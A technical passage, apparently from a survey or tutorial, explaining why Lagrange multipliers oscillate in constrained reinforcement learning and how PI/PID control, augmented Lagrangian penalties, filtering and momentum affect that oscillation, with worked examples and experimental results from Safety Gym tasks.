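From update 20 on, the policy switches between p = 1 and p = 0 forever. The average cost approaches the limit of one half, but each individual policy has a cost of either 0 or 1. A smaller dual step does not stop the switching. With K_I = 0.01, λ takes nearly 200 updates to come within 0.005 of its optimal value and then stays there, but the cost still jumps between 0 and 1, so a nearly settled multiplier does not prove that the policy has settled.

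In actual training, the policy changes in small steps rather than switching to its full best reply. Moskovitz and colleagues used an update that changes the log-odds of the costly action in proportion to 1 − λ. The constraint violation in turn changes λ, and neither equation has a damping term. In their runs, the plain method cycled smoothly around the saddle point instead of jumping.

This example doesn't need a random policy. An agent that takes the free action in the first state and the costly one in the second alternates between them, and with a random starting state its p is exactly one half. But if the limit falls to 0.4, it does need one. The four deterministic policies have costs of 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, so the only one within the limit earns nothing, while an agent that takes the costly action with probability 0.4 earns 0.4.

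An ordinary decision problem with a fixed reward always has a deterministic optimal policy, so no fixed penalty can make a random policy the only optimum. Drawing on Csaba Szepesvári's blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), Moskovitz and colleagues use the term "scalarization fallacy" for the belief that one could find λ*, fix it and solve the resulting ordinary problem. In the two-state problem, fixing λ at 1 makes the penalised reward of every action zero, so the policy that always takes the costly action is as good as any other, although its cost is twice the limit.

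The general reason, given in *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (2024), is that the set of policies that maximise the Lagrangian at λ* differs from the set that solve the constrained problem. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) shows that a broader class of problems, which includes CMDPs, cannot be formulated with a fixed reward function.

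How much this matters depends on the shape of the trade-off between return and cost. With finitely many states and actions, a plot of the best return at each cost limit consists of straight segments that join deterministic policies, and λ* is the slope at the limit. If the limit falls inside a long segment, very different policies tie at λ*, and a small change in λ moves the best reply from one end of the segment to the other. If the segments are short, the plot is nearly a smooth curve with curvature a, and fixing λ at λ* gives a cost close to the limit. This may be why Spoor and colleagues found that a well-chosen fixed multiplier did as well as a learned one on two of their four tasks.

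*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses this switching. Its policy takes the state and λ as inputs, and λ follows its usual update rule. In the two-state problem, such a policy would take the costly action whenever λ is below 1 and the free one whenever it is above 1, so its long-run average cost would meet the limit. Meeting a limit only on average is suitable for an energy or money budget, but not for a limit on collisions.

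### Walking and lying down

Moskovitz and colleagues found the same switching in a larger task, where a simulated two-legged figure called Walker earned reward for walking and a constraint limited its height. In individual runs, the plain method alternated between producing a figure that walked normally and ignored the limit, and one that lay on the ground and earned little. Training often ended at one of these extremes. The optimistic updates they propose produced a compromise, a figure that walked on its knees.

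A learning curve averaged over several random seeds can look smooth and stay near the constraint limit even when no single run does, because the runs peak at different times and their swings partly cancel. For eight runs with equal swings and unrelated timing, the typical swing of the mean is 1/√8, or about 35%, of the swing in each run. Published learning curves are usually means over seeds, so plots of single runs, or violations computed per run before averaging, are better evidence of damping.

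Two other tasks show the agent's behavior in each half of the cycle. In Reacher, an arm earned reward for keeping its tip in a target area, under a constraint on its velocity. The plain method ended with the arm either holding still inside the area or swinging in fast circles regardless of the target. In a game of catching falling balls, time spent in the three leftmost columns incurred cost. When λ was rising, the agent caught the balls but lingered on the left, and after λ dropped, it ignored the balls that fell there.

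The cost limit determines whether a task oscillates. If the limit is zero and costs cannot be negative, the violation is never negative, so λ can only rise and the policy ends up minimising cost. If the limit equals the highest possible cost, λ can only fall, and the policy ends up maximising reward. The Walker task did not oscillate at its most extreme height limits. Moskovitz and colleagues also report that earlier researchers deliberately chose extreme limits for a widely used set of constrained control tasks to avoid oscillations, so good results on those tasks are weak evidence that a method damps them.

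### Generative adversarial networks

Much of the theory of this rotation came from research on image generators called generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN consists of two neural networks trained against each other. The generator produces artificial samples, and the discriminator tries to tell them from real data.

Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, reduced this to one parameter per network. In their Dirac-GAN, all real data sit at zero, the generator always outputs the number θ, and the discriminator is a straight line through zero with slope ψ. Both parameters are zero at the solution, and near it the training equations are those of the game xy. They prove that θ² + ψ² stays constant in continuous time and that simultaneous steps increase the distance from the solution at every learning rate. In their experiments, alternating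 steps produced stable cycles.

Their explanation is much like the one for overshoot. While the generator's output is away from its target of zero, the discriminator's slope pushes it back and grows steeper. The slope is steepest just as the output reaches zero, so it pushes the output past zero.

Updating the two networks at different speeds did not stop the cycling in the Dirac-GAN. Extra updates of one network do not stop it either, because under the Dirac-GAN formula, n generator updates and m discriminator updates per round act like one update of each network with a step size √(nm) times as large. If the same holds for a policy without curvature, taking ten policy steps per multiplier update has the same effect as making the step size about three times as large, and the cycle remains.

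Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues (2018), in *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games*, provide a way to separate rotation from damping in any differentiable game, which Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues (2019), in *Differentiable Game Mechanics*, develop at greater length. They take the matrix of derivatives of the players' joint gradient and split it into a symmetric and an antisymmetric part. For the earlier model with K_I = 1, and with a semicolon between rows, the split is

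[a, 1; −1, 0] = [a, 0; 0, 0] + [0, 1; −1, 0].

The symmetric part contains only the curvature a, which pulls the pair inwards. The antisymmetric part rotates the pair around the saddle point. When the symmetric part is zero everywhere, as in the game xy, the squared length of the joint gradient stays constant in continuous time, like the energy of a frictionless pendulum.

Gidel and colleagues tried to bring the pair inwards by changing the momentum, the share of the previous step that an optimiser adds to the current one. Standard training uses a positive share, which speeds up ordinary minimisation. In the bilinear game, a share of −0.5 for one player made alternating steps converge, but simultaneous steps diverged with the small negative values their proof covers. The alternating steps converge slowly, taking about 620 steps, or eight turns, to halve the distance to the saddle point with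 η = 0.1. Zhang (2020), in *On the Suboptimality of Negative Momentum for Minimax Optimization*, later showed that negative momentum speeds up local convergence for a class of curved games, though not to the best possible rate.

### What carries over to a multiplier

The rotation carries over directly, because λ weights the cost gradient in the policy's update and the cost determines how fast λ changes. The damping carries over only in part, because a discriminator's objective can have curvature in its own parameters, whereas the Lagrangian is linear in λ. The lower right entry of the symmetric matrix is therefore always zero.

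Mescheder and colleagues restored convergence in GANs by penalising the discriminator's slope. The equivalent for a multiplier subtracts ελ²/2 from the function that λ maximises, so λ changes at the rate K_I(g − ελ). This adds damping but also moves the equilibrium. In the Dirac-GAN the correct slope is zero, so the penalty disappears at the solution. A multiplier usually must settle at a positive value, where λ stops changing only when g = ελ. With ε = 0.5 and a multiplier near 1, the cost settles about 0.5 above the limit.

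An entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for choosing actions more randomly, also adds curvature because entropy is not linear in the occupancy measure. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) studies a problem in which both players are regularised, including with such a bonus. The bonus also shifts the solution, so stronger damping comes with a larger bias.

Another GAN remedy is to minimise the squared length of the joint gradient. Balduzzi and colleagues show that this converges in purely rotational games under mild conditions. According to Moskovitz and colleagues, the multiplier's part of the gradient turns this minimisation into apprenticeship learning, a hard optimisation problem in itself, in which the task is to match a given pattern of behaviour.

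Constrained training is easier to monitor than GAN training. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that a game without a single objective has no direct measure of progress, so GAN researchers have to judge training by looking at samples or by substitute scores. In a CMDP, every batch of episodes gives an estimate of the constraint violation, and a derivative term can use the change between successive estimates.

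## PID control of the multiplier

The standard multiplier update uses only the accumulated violation. Stooke and colleagues added a term for the current violation and a term for the latest rise in cost, which makes the update a full PID controller. The policy update needs no change because the controller still passes it a single number, λ.

### The algorithm

The controller stores two numbers between updates: the accumulated violation I, which starts at 0, and the previous cost J_prev. When a new batch supplies a cost J_C, the controller carries out five lines:

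1. Δ ← J_C − d
2. ∂ ← max(0, J_C − J_prev)
3. I ← max(0, I + Δ)
4. λ ← max(0, K_P·Δ + K_I·I + K_D·∂)
5. J_prev ← J_C

Line 1 computes the violation, which earlier sections called g. Line 2 computes the derivative and counts only increases, so this term resists a rising cost without slowing a falling one. Line 3 keeps the integral from going below zero, so a long safe period does not offset later violations. Line 4 adds the weighted terms and projects the sum to keep it nonnegative, because the proportional term is negative whenever the cost is below the limit. With K_P and K_D at zero, the five lines reduce to the ordinary update.

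Here are five batches for the wheeled robot, with a limit of 25, an earlier batch exactly at the limit, K_I = 0.01 and K_P = K_D = 0.05:

| Cost | Violation, Δ | Integral term | Proportional term | Derivative term | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | 6 | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.66 |
| 37 | 12 | 0.18 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 1.08 |
| 33 | 8 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.66 |
| 27 | 2 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.38 |
| 18 | −7 | 0.21 | −0.35 | 0 | 0 |

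The full multiplier peaks with the cost in the second batch, while the integral term peaks in the fourth, when the cost is almost back at the limit. In the third batch λ falls although the cost is still 8 over the limit. Even without the derivative term, it would fall from 0.78 to 0.66. Sohrabi and colleagues describe this as proactive behaviour because once the violation has shrunk enough, the controller lowers the penalty, whereas gradient ascent would keep raising it. In the last batch the terms add up to −0.14, so the projection sets λ to 0 although the integral is still 0.21.

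The ratio K_P/K_I is the number of updates the integral term would need to match the proportional term's immediate response to a steady violation. It is 5 in the table and 1,000 in some of the 2020 experiments, which used K_P = 1 and K_I = 0.001.

A fast response also passes measurement errors into λ. At K_P = 1, an error of 10 in the estimated cost moves the multiplier by 10. Stooke and colleagues therefore compute the proportional term from an exponential moving average, which gives the old average a weight of 0.95 and the new measurement 0.05. If the errors in successive batches are independent, this reduces their typical size to 16% of its original value, but the measurements used are then, on average, 19 iterations older than the latest one. The derivative term gives the old average a weight of 0.9 and compares costs 15 iterations apart.

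They also train two value networks, one to predict future reward and one to predict future cost. Earlier methods trained a single network on the penalised reward, so its predictions become outdated whenever λ changes. This matters more for a controller that can change λ sharply between batches.

### Friction from the proportional term

The equation of the mass on a spring shows what the proportional term does. As before, x stands for the policy parameters, f for the negative return and g for the violation. The integral term grows at the rate K_I·g, and the proportional term K_P·g changes at the rate K_P·g′, so

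λ′ = K_I·g + K_P·g′.

By the chain rule, the violation changes at the rate g′ = ∇gᵀx′. Differentiating the policy's equation of motion gave x″ = −A x′ − λ′∇g, and inserting the new λ′ leads to

x″ + (A + K_P ∇g∇gᵀ) x′ + K_I·g∇g = 0.

The spring term is the same as before, but the damping matrix A has gained K_P ∇g∇gᵀ (Stooke and colleagues call the coefficient β). This addition cannot make the damping negative in any direction, because vᵀ∇g∇gᵀv = (∇gᵀv)² ≥ 0 for any vector v. In Platt and Barr's energy argument, the system now loses an extra K_P·(g′)² of energy per unit of time. This extra loss is greatest when the cost is changing fastest. At rest g′ is zero, so the added term does not move the solution.

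The friction acts only on movements that change the cost. When the policy moves along the surface where g = 0, any damping must come from the objective and the constraint. This is enough at a strict constrained optimum that satisfies the usual second-order condition, because the Lagrangian curves the right way along the surface and the proportional term can supply any curvature missing across it.

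In the model with one cost and one multiplier, the new equation is

u″ + (a + K_P)u′ + K_I·u = 0,

with damping ratio ζ = (a + K_P)/(2√K_I). Proportional control therefore works even at a = 0, where the plain method circles the saddle point forever. For a = 0.2 and K_I = 1, the ratio was 0.1. Setting K_P = 1.8 raises it to 1, and the solution becomes u = t·e^(−t). The violation peaks at 1/e, or about 0.37, instead of 0.86, and never changes sign. At the peak λ is already 0.93, of which the proportional term supplies 0.66. The multiplier later reaches 1.08 before it settles at 1, whereas integral control alone took it to 1.73.

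The total excess over the limit falls from 3.69 to 1, but the net violation was 1 before and is still 1. The proportional term vanishes when the cost settles at the limit, so the integral term must in the end supply all of λ*, and building it takes a net violation of (λ* − λ₀)/K_I as before. Proportional control only removes the extra excess that later shortfalls had cancelled. To reduce the rest, a designer has to raise K_I, and K_P must rise with it to keep the damping ratio at 1:

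| K_I | Peak, integral only | Total excess, integral only | K_P for ζ = 1 | Peak with this K_P | Total excess with this K_P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.68 | 100 | 0 | 3.68 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 2.09 | 15.4 | 0.43 | 1.16 | 10 |
| 1 | 0.86 | 3.69 | 1.8 | 0.37 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 1.06 | 6.12 | 0.12 | 0.1 |

Raising K_P further lowers the peak but prolongs the violation. At K_I = 1 and K_P = 4.8, the cost peaks at 0.18 over the limit and then takes about five times as long to return, so the total excess is again 1. Such a run has a low mean violation but a high violation rate. Sohrabi and colleagues saw a similar effect when they pruned image classifiers. A larger K_P first reduced the overshoot, but beyond some point the networks finished training with more active parameters than the constraint allowed.

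Without an integral term, proportional control would never bring the cost down to the limit. With K_I = 0 and K_P = 1.8, the modelled cost settles 0.5 above the limit, compared with 5 above without any penalty. The gap remains because the penalty depends only on the current violation, so it would vanish if the violation did.

### What the derivative term anticipates

The derivative term responds to how fast the cost is rising, so it can act before the cost reaches the limit. Suppose the robot's cost rises from 10 to 15 between two batches, with the limit at 25 and the integral at zero. The violation is −10, so a PI controller leaves λ at 0. Adding a derivative term with a gain above 2·K_P makes the sum positive, so the controller penalises the cost while it is still 10 units below the limit.

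Its effect on the dynamics differs from that of the proportional term. Adding K_D·g′ to λ puts K_D·g″ into λ′, and expanding g″ gives

g″ = ∇gᵀx″ + x′ᵀ(∇²g)x′.

The first part contains the acceleration x″, so it adds inertia instead of friction. Stooke and colleagues collect this inertia in B = 1 + K_D∇g∇gᵀ, where 1 is the identity matrix, and multiplying the equation by B⁻¹ weakens both the damping and the spring. The second part is a force that depends on how the cost curves along the direction of travel. It pushes the cost down when the cost curves upward, and pushes it up when the cost curves downward, even during a violation. Stooke and colleagues note that the method acts predictively for this reason but may be prone to instability.

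The one-variable model has no such curvature, so the derivative term only adds inertia. With K_I = 1 and K_D = 1, the cost rises from the limit at half its former speed and peaks at 0.64 instead of 0.86. The added inertia also makes the oscillation last longer, as a heavier mass would on the same spring with the same friction. Counting only cost increases, as line 2 does, removes the extra inertia while the cost falls but adds no friction, so at a = 0 the cost still cycles forever, with swings about 0.71 times as large. In this model, derivative control can therefore lower the first peak, but it cannot replace the proportional term as a damper.

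The derivative term is more useful when measurements are delayed. If a reading is τ time units old, adding τ times its rate of change estimates the present value. A derivative gain of K_P·τ therefore approximately corrects the proportional term for the delay, just as a proportional gain of K_I·τ compensates for the damping lost when the integral term is delayed. Measurements in these experiments were delayed because an episode spans about eight policies and the moving average adds lag.

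Noise in the cost estimates limits how useful the derivative term can be. If each estimate has a typical error of 10, the difference between two of them has a typical error of 14, while the true change from one iteration to the next may be only 1. Over 15 iterations the same trend adds up to 15 and the error is still 14, which is why the comparison interval is long. Counting only increases also introduces a bias. When the true cost is constant, random errors of this size average zero, but their positive parts average 5.6, so noise produces a permanent penalty of about 5.6·K_D. The integral term can offset this penalty by settling lower, but if the penalty is larger than λ*, the agent stays below the limit unnecessarily. Smoothing removes the bias only if it comes before the projection in line 2.

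### The quadratic penalty under another name

Optimisation researchers had a remedy for the same oscillations long before 2020. The augmented Lagrangian method, which dates from 1969, adds a quadratic penalty ½c·g² to the Lagrangian, with a fixed coefficient c. The gradient of this penalty is c·g∇g, so the policy follows

x′ = −∇f − (λ + c·g)∇g,

while λ continues to accumulate violations. A PI controller sends the policy a multiplier of K_I times the accumulated violation, plus K_P·g. If M denotes the accumulated part, the policy sees M + c·g under the augmented Lagrangian and M + K_P·g under PI control. The policy gradients are identical when c = K_P.

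Stooke and colleagues compared the two methods and concluded that PI control has an advantage. They write the damping matrix of the penalty method as

A + c∇g∇gᵀ + c·g∇²g

and that of PI control as A + K_P∇g∇gᵀ. The penalty seems to bring in an extra Hessian term, c·g∇²g, which can be negative and so reduce the damping.

The difference disappears once λ is written out. In both formulas A stands for ∇²f + λ∇²g, but λ is M in the penalty method and M + K_P·g in PI control, so PI control's A already includes the term K_P·g∇²g. For example, let M = 0.5, g = 2, ∇²g = 2 and c = K_P = 1. Then M∇²g + c·g∇²g = 1 + 4 = 5 in the penalty method, and (M + K_P·g)∇²g = 2.5 × 2 = 5 in PI control. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise*, derive the same Hessian for the augmented Lagrangian, which is the Hessian of the ordinary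 Lagrangian at the multiplier M + c·g, plus c∇g∇gᵀ.

Stooke and colleagues also argue that PI control leaves the Lagrangian and the policy update unchanged. This is true in programming terms, since a designer can replace the multiplier rule without editing the policy's training code. But the claim that nobody had considered a proportional-integral rule for a learned multiplier is true only of the rule's form, because in continuous time Platt and Barr's modified method has the same equations, with c in place of K_P. Platt and Barr cite a theorem that the damping matrix is positive definite at the constrained optimum when c is above some threshold c*. In their decoding task, any c from 0.02 to 2.0 damped the oscillations, and c = 0.2 worked for both 5 × 5 and 20 × 20 matrices. This hundredfold range is early evidence that K_P does not need fine tuning, although the task was far simpler than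 training a robot.

Some recent work has returned to the explicit penalty. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* uses a neural network to output a separate multiplier for every state and adds a quadratic penalty to stabilise training. It rejects PID control, arguing that it adds hyperparameters, lacks theoretical guarantees and often fails to beat plain gradient ascent. The equivalence has since weakened the objection about guarantees, and the paper's own effective multiplier has the form M + c·g at each state.

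### Exact conditions for the equivalence

Equal gradients at one moment do not guarantee equal training runs, since real algorithms take discrete steps and apply projections. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien prove that the two methods produce the same sequence of policy parameters under these conditions:

- The constraint is an equality, g = 0, so λ needs no projection.
- K_P equals c, and neither changes during training.
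- Each multiplier update goes with exactly one policy step. PI control updates the multiplier first, and the augmented Lagrangian method updates the policy first.
- The policy's optimiser uses only gradients. Plain gradient descent and Adam, the most common optimiser in deep learning, both qualify.
- The starting multiplier for PI control is higher by (c − K_I)·g₀, where g₀ is the initial violation.

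The proof is a change of variables. Let the augmented Lagrangian method update its multiplier by M_t = M_{t−1} + K_I·g_t, and define λ_{t+1} = M_t + K_P·g_t, the multiplier that the policy sees. Subtracting the same expression for the step before gives

λ_{t+1} = λ_t + K_I·g_t + K_P(g_t − g_{t−1}),

which is PI control in recursive form, also known as dual optimistic ascent. As a numerical check, they minimised ½x² subject to eˣ = e from a start at x = 2. The two runs traced the same path although their stored multipliers differed.

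For inequality constraints such as a cost limit, the proven link between PI control and the augmented Lagrangian method is weaker. This version of PI control projects the multiplier once per update, while the augmented Lagrangian method projects it twice, so their paths can differ. Both methods still converge locally to the same solutions under strict complementary slackness, which means that each constraint either binds with a positive multiplier or is slack with a multiplier of zero. This condition excludes the case where the best unconstrained policy meets the limit exactly.

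The augmented Lagrangian method and PI control can also differ in how fast they reduce a leftover multiplier when a constraint has slack. The augmented Lagrangian method scales the multiplier by 1 − K_I/c at each update, so with K_I = 0.001 and c = 1, halving it takes almost 700 updates. PI control sets it to zero immediately.

The five-line algorithm is closer to the augmented Lagrangian than this recursive form. It projects the integral in line 3 and the sum in line 4, so without smoothing and the derivative term it takes the same policy steps as a one-sided augmented Lagrangian with the ordinary projected multiplier update. The recursive form can behave differently below the limit. Suppose the robot's cost has dropped to 5, λ and the integral are both zero, and the cost then climbs to 20. With the gains from the earlier table, the five-line algorithm without the derivative term leaves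 λ at 0. The recursive form adds 0.05 × 15 for the rise and subtracts 0.05 for the slack, which gives λ = 0.70, a substantial penalty on a policy within its limit. Two implementations of PI control may therefore train different agents.

The one-step condition matters most for reinforcement learning. If the policy takes several steps per multiplier update, only the first follows the augmented Lagrangian. The later ones follow the plain Lagrangian with a frozen multiplier. The two-state example with the costly action shows the extreme case, where training finds the full best reply before each multiplier update. The gains are K_I = 0.1 and K_P = 1, and the accumulated part of λ starts at 0.7. A policy that always takes the costly action has a violation of 0.5, so λ becomes 0.75 + 0.5 = 1.25 and the best reply is to never take it. The violation is then −0.5, so λ becomes 0.70 − 0.5 = 0.20 and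 the policy switches back. This cycle repeats forever, and proportional control has made the swings in λ larger.

The explicit penalty with c = 1 handles the same problem easily. Starting from λ = 0.7, the best reply is to take the costly action 80% of the time, because the quadratic term makes both extremes unattractive. The classical update then adds c·g = 0.3, which raises λ to 1, and the next best reply is exactly one half. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien therefore recommend the explicit augmented Lagrangian when a designer optimises the policy thoroughly between multiplier updates. They also recommend it for optimisers that use second derivatives, since the substitution matches the gradients of the two objectives but not their Hessians.

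The proof does not cover the 2020 experiments, which used eight policy gradient steps per multiplier update, a smoothed proportional input and an inequality constraint. PPO keeps those eight steps small, so the policy stays far from a full best response. The equivalence is a plausible explanation of why PI control worked in those experiments, but it does not guarantee that result.

Under their conditions, Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien also carry over results about damping. Near a strict local optimum that meets standard regularity conditions, oscillation stops once K_P passes some finite threshold, and just below that threshold its frequency shrinks with the square root of the remaining distance. The one-variable model shows the same pattern, with a threshold of 1.8. At K_P = 1.7, its cost still oscillates at 31% of the original frequency. Very large values of K_P make the problem ill-conditioned,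 which means that it reacts far more strongly in some directions than in others and forces small steps. If the model's multiplier and then its policy each take one full step per unit of time, the swings grow once K_P exceeds 1.3, which is below the 1.8 that would be ideal with small steps.

### The 2020 experiments

Stooke and colleagues tested the method with PPO on four Safety Gym tasks: PointGoal1 (cost limit 25), CarButton1 (50), DoggoGoal2 (50) and DoggoButton1 (200). On each task they varied K_I over at least three orders of magnitude and compared integral control with PI control at K_P = 0.25 and K_P = 1. They judged each setting by its cumulative violation and final return. Each point in their comparison is an average over four runs.

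On DoggoGoal2, proportional control reduced most oscillations to the level of the noise for K_I above 0.0001, and returns stayed fairly high up to a K_I of about 0.1. Some PI settings achieved a combination of high return and low cumulative violation that no integral-only setting matched. PI control lowered cumulative violation over a wide range of K_I on all four tasks. Single runs on DoggoButton1 with K_I = 0.01 showed the damping at limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200. Because these are single runs, their smooth curves cannot come from averaging oscillations with different timing.

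Proportional control helps at small K_I, even though it cannot reduce the net violation in the model, because a slow integral term does not converge within a training run. With K_I = 0.0001 and a = 0.2, the modelled excess over the first 1,000 time units is about 3,900 under integral control alone and about 490 with K_P = 1.8. The proportional term holds the cost near the limit while the integral is still growing, and the run ends before the rest of the violation has occurred.

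The advantage disappeared above a K_I of about 0.1 because the fast integral term dominated. One possible reason is that a fixed K_P contributes less to the damping ratio as K_I grows. Smoothing probably contributes as well. A faster multiplier shortens the cycle, and an average that lags by 19 iterations cannot follow a cycle of a few dozen.

Fast integral control is not a good substitute for the proportional term. On DoggoButton1, it produced an erratic penalty and lower return, while PI control with K_I = 0.001 damped most of the oscillation and kept the weight on cost relatively steady, so the agent could learn about reward at every iteration.

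Adding derivative control to either integral or PI control removed the overshoot on DoggoButton1. It also slowed the cost's approach to the limit from below, which gives a person or program monitoring the system more time to step in. In another test, the limit rose after 5 million training steps, from 10 to 35 on PointGoal1 and from 50 to 100 on CarButton1. The derivative term made the cost climb more gradually towards the new limit and overshoot it less. This fits the model, in which extra inertia slows the first rise.

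Most of these results appear as curves without a stated percentage reduction, and four runs are few for tasks this noisy. The evidence is stronger for the proportional term than for the derivative term, because the proportional term's improvement recurred on four tasks and across many values of K_I. The derivative results come from fewer settings, and their success depends on smoothing choices that the experiments did not vary separately.

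### Choosing the gains

Stooke and colleagues tuned the gains by hand instead of using one of control engineering's many systematic methods, and presented this as a sign that their controller is easy to use. The wide range of workable K_I values supports that claim, but they tried only two positive values of K_P in the main comparison. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien suggest borrowing a schedule from augmented Lagrangian methods. In their one-dimensional example, K_P doubled whenever the violation was at least 0.01 and had shrunk by less than 1% since the last step, and this schedule prevented x from overshooting. Noisy cost estimates could make the same rule double K_P repeatedly, so an agent's designer would have to smooth the violation first or check it less often.

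The gains also depend on the reward scale, because λ* does. To remove this dependence, Stooke and colleagues multiply the cost gradient by ‖∇J‖/‖∇J_C‖, the ratio of the lengths of the reward and cost gradients, so that both gradients have equal influence at λ = 1. With this rescaling, the learning curves on PointGoal1 were nearly identical when they multiplied all rewards by 0.1, 1 or 10, whereas without it the same gains gave very different runs.

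## Filtering, momentum and adaptive step sizes

The measurement errors that a PID controller passes into the multiplier are large because each cost estimate comes from few episodes. In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) collect 20,000 steps per update, or 20 episodes of 1,000 steps. If the cost of a single episode typically differs from the mean by 30, the average of 20 episodes is off by about 6.7. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adjusts λ after every episode, so its error would be 30. Halving the error takes four times as many episodes per update, and λ then changes a quarter as often.

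Averaging over past updates needs no extra episodes. An exponential moving average ξ mixes each new violation into the old average:

ξ_t = νξ_{t−1} + (1 − ν)g_t,

where ν, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the old average. A measurement that is k updates old has weight (1 − ν)νᵏ, so the average age of the measurements, or lag, is ν/(1 − ν) updates. If the errors are independent, averaging multiplies their typical size by √((1 − ν)/(1 + ν)).

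| ν | Lag in updates | Remaining error | Remaining damping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 58% | 98% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 23% | 53% |
| 0.95 | 19 | 16% | 21% |
| 0.99 | 99 | 7% | 1% |

The last column shows the share of the proportional term's damping that remains after averaging when the cost oscillates with a period of 60 updates. Raising ν from 0.9 to 0.99 removes about two thirds of the remaining error but nearly all of the remaining damping. The same average would preserve more damping if the cost oscillated more slowly.

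### Which term to filter

Lag does more harm in the integral term than in the proportional term. Rearranging the formula for ξ gives

g_t = ξ_t + (ν/(1 − ν))(ξ_t − ξ_{t−1}),

and adding this up from ξ = 0 gives

sum of ξ = sum of g − (ν/(1 − ν))ξ_t.

Integrating the filtered violation is the same as integrating the raw violation and adding a proportional term with gain −K_I times the filter's lag. A positive proportional gain adds damping, so this term removes it. In the model with one cost and one multiplier, with a = 0.2, K_I = 0.1 and small steps, the oscillation grows once the lag exceeds about 3.3 units of time. The filter reduces the jitter in λ from one update to the next, but it does little to reduce the slow drift from accumulated errors.

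Filtering only the proportional term avoids the instability. The filter's lag weakens the damping, as in the table, but cannot make it negative in this model.

*Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) filters the accumulated error instead. A tight limit and an unsafe initial policy make the ordinary running total I grow quickly, so the paper replaces it with I + w(g − I). But this makes I a moving average, which stops growing once it reaches the current violation. The cost therefore settles above the limit, as it does under proportional control without an integral term.

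### The νPI controller

Sohrabi and colleagues call their controller νPI. It filters the proportional term and leaves the integral alone:

λ_{t+1} = λ₀ + K_P·ξ_t + K_I(g₀ + g₁ + … + g_t),

followed by the projection at zero for an inequality constraint. Before projection, subtracting the same formula for the previous update gives the recursive form

λ_{t+1} = λ_t + K_I·g_t + K_P(1 − ν)(g_t − ξ_{t−1}).

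The last term raises λ when the new violation is above the moving average and lowers λ when it is below. With ν = 0, the rule is ordinary PI control, and if the two gains are also equal, it is optimistic gradient ascent.

This is a small algorithmic change, because Stooke and colleagues had already smoothed their proportional input with ν = 0.95. The larger contributions are an analysis of momentum and experiments outside reinforcement learning.

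Sohrabi and colleagues recommend starting ξ at the first violation g₀ so that the first step matches gradient ascent, but their formula then gives a first step of (K_I + K_P)g₀. Only ξ₀ = 0 gives the match, and their appendix lists zero as the value used in practice. With K_P = 8 and K_I = 0.0008, which they used in one pruning experiment, starting at g₀ makes the first step about 10,000 times too large.

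### Momentum as a negative proportional gain

Polyak momentum, the standard kind, uses a share β of the previous step:

φ_{t+1} = βφ_t + αg_t, λ_{t+1} = λ_t + φ_{t+1},

where α is the step size. Nesterov momentum also adds β(φ_{t+1} − φ_t) to λ. Sohrabi and colleagues prove that both are special cases of νPI, for any β other than 1, with ν = β, K_I = α/(1 − β) and ξ₀ = (1 − β)g₀. The proportional gains are

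- Polyak: K_P = −αβ/(1 − β)²
- Nesterov: K_P = −αβ²/(1 − β)².

In Polyak momentum, the step φ is α/(1 − β) times a moving average of the violation. The method therefore integrates a filtered violation, and its proportional gain K_P is −K_I times the filter's lag, β/(1 − β). With α = 0.01 and β = 0.9, K_I is 0.1 and K_P is −0.9. Nesterov momentum has a slightly weaker negative K_P of −0.81 at the same settings.

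These values are enough to destabilise the model. With a = 0.2, gradient ascent at a step size of α = 0.01 brought the cost back to the limit without oscillating. Adding momentum with β = 0.9 makes the swings grow by about 30% per cycle when the multiplier and then the policy each take one full step per unit of time. This is partly because momentum makes K_I ten times as large. Reducing α to 0.001 restores K_I = 0.01 and stops the growth, but the damping ratio is still only a little over 0.5, and the cost now overshoots.

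A negative β gives Polyak momentum a positive K_P, which is consistent with the benefit of negative momentum in GANs. This K_P is small, though, and never exceeds α/4 for β between −1 and 0. Nesterov momentum cannot give a positive K_P because its formula contains β², so making β negative does not change the sign.

The table below shows the effect in a single update. It lists the change in λ under four rules, ignoring the projection, when the wheeled robot's previous violation and the moving average are both 12. All four rules have K_I = 0.01, and the two PI rules also have K_P = 0.05.

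| New violation | Gradient ascent | PI, ν = 0 | νPI, ν = 0.9 | Polyak, β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | +0.150 | +0.300 | +0.165 | +0.123 |
| 11 | +0.110 | +0.060 | +0.105 | +0.119 |
| 6 | +0.060 | −0.240 | +0.030 | +0.114 |
| −3 | −0.030 | −0.780 | −0.105 | +0.105 |

Sohrabi and colleagues distinguish three modes of the PI update. When the violation rises above its average, or the cost falls below the limit, λ moves faster than under gradient ascent. When the violation has improved slightly, λ rises more slowly. When it has improved enough, λ falls although the cost is still over the limit. The change from slower growth to a decrease comes at a fraction ψ of the average violation, where

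ψ = K_P(1 − ν)/(K_I + K_P(1 − ν)).

Without filtering, λ rises here only when the violation exceeds 10. With ν = 0.9, the threshold drops to 4, so the filtered rule still raises λ at a violation of 6.

Positive momentum, by contrast, responds less than gradient ascent to a worsening violation, but it raises λ almost twice as much as gradient ascent when the violation halves from 12 to 6. For λ to fall at that update, the violation would have to be below −108 instead of 6, which is impossible because the limit is 25 and costs cannot be negative. Positive momentum therefore keeps raising λ even after the cost falls below the limit.

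### Experiments in supervised learning

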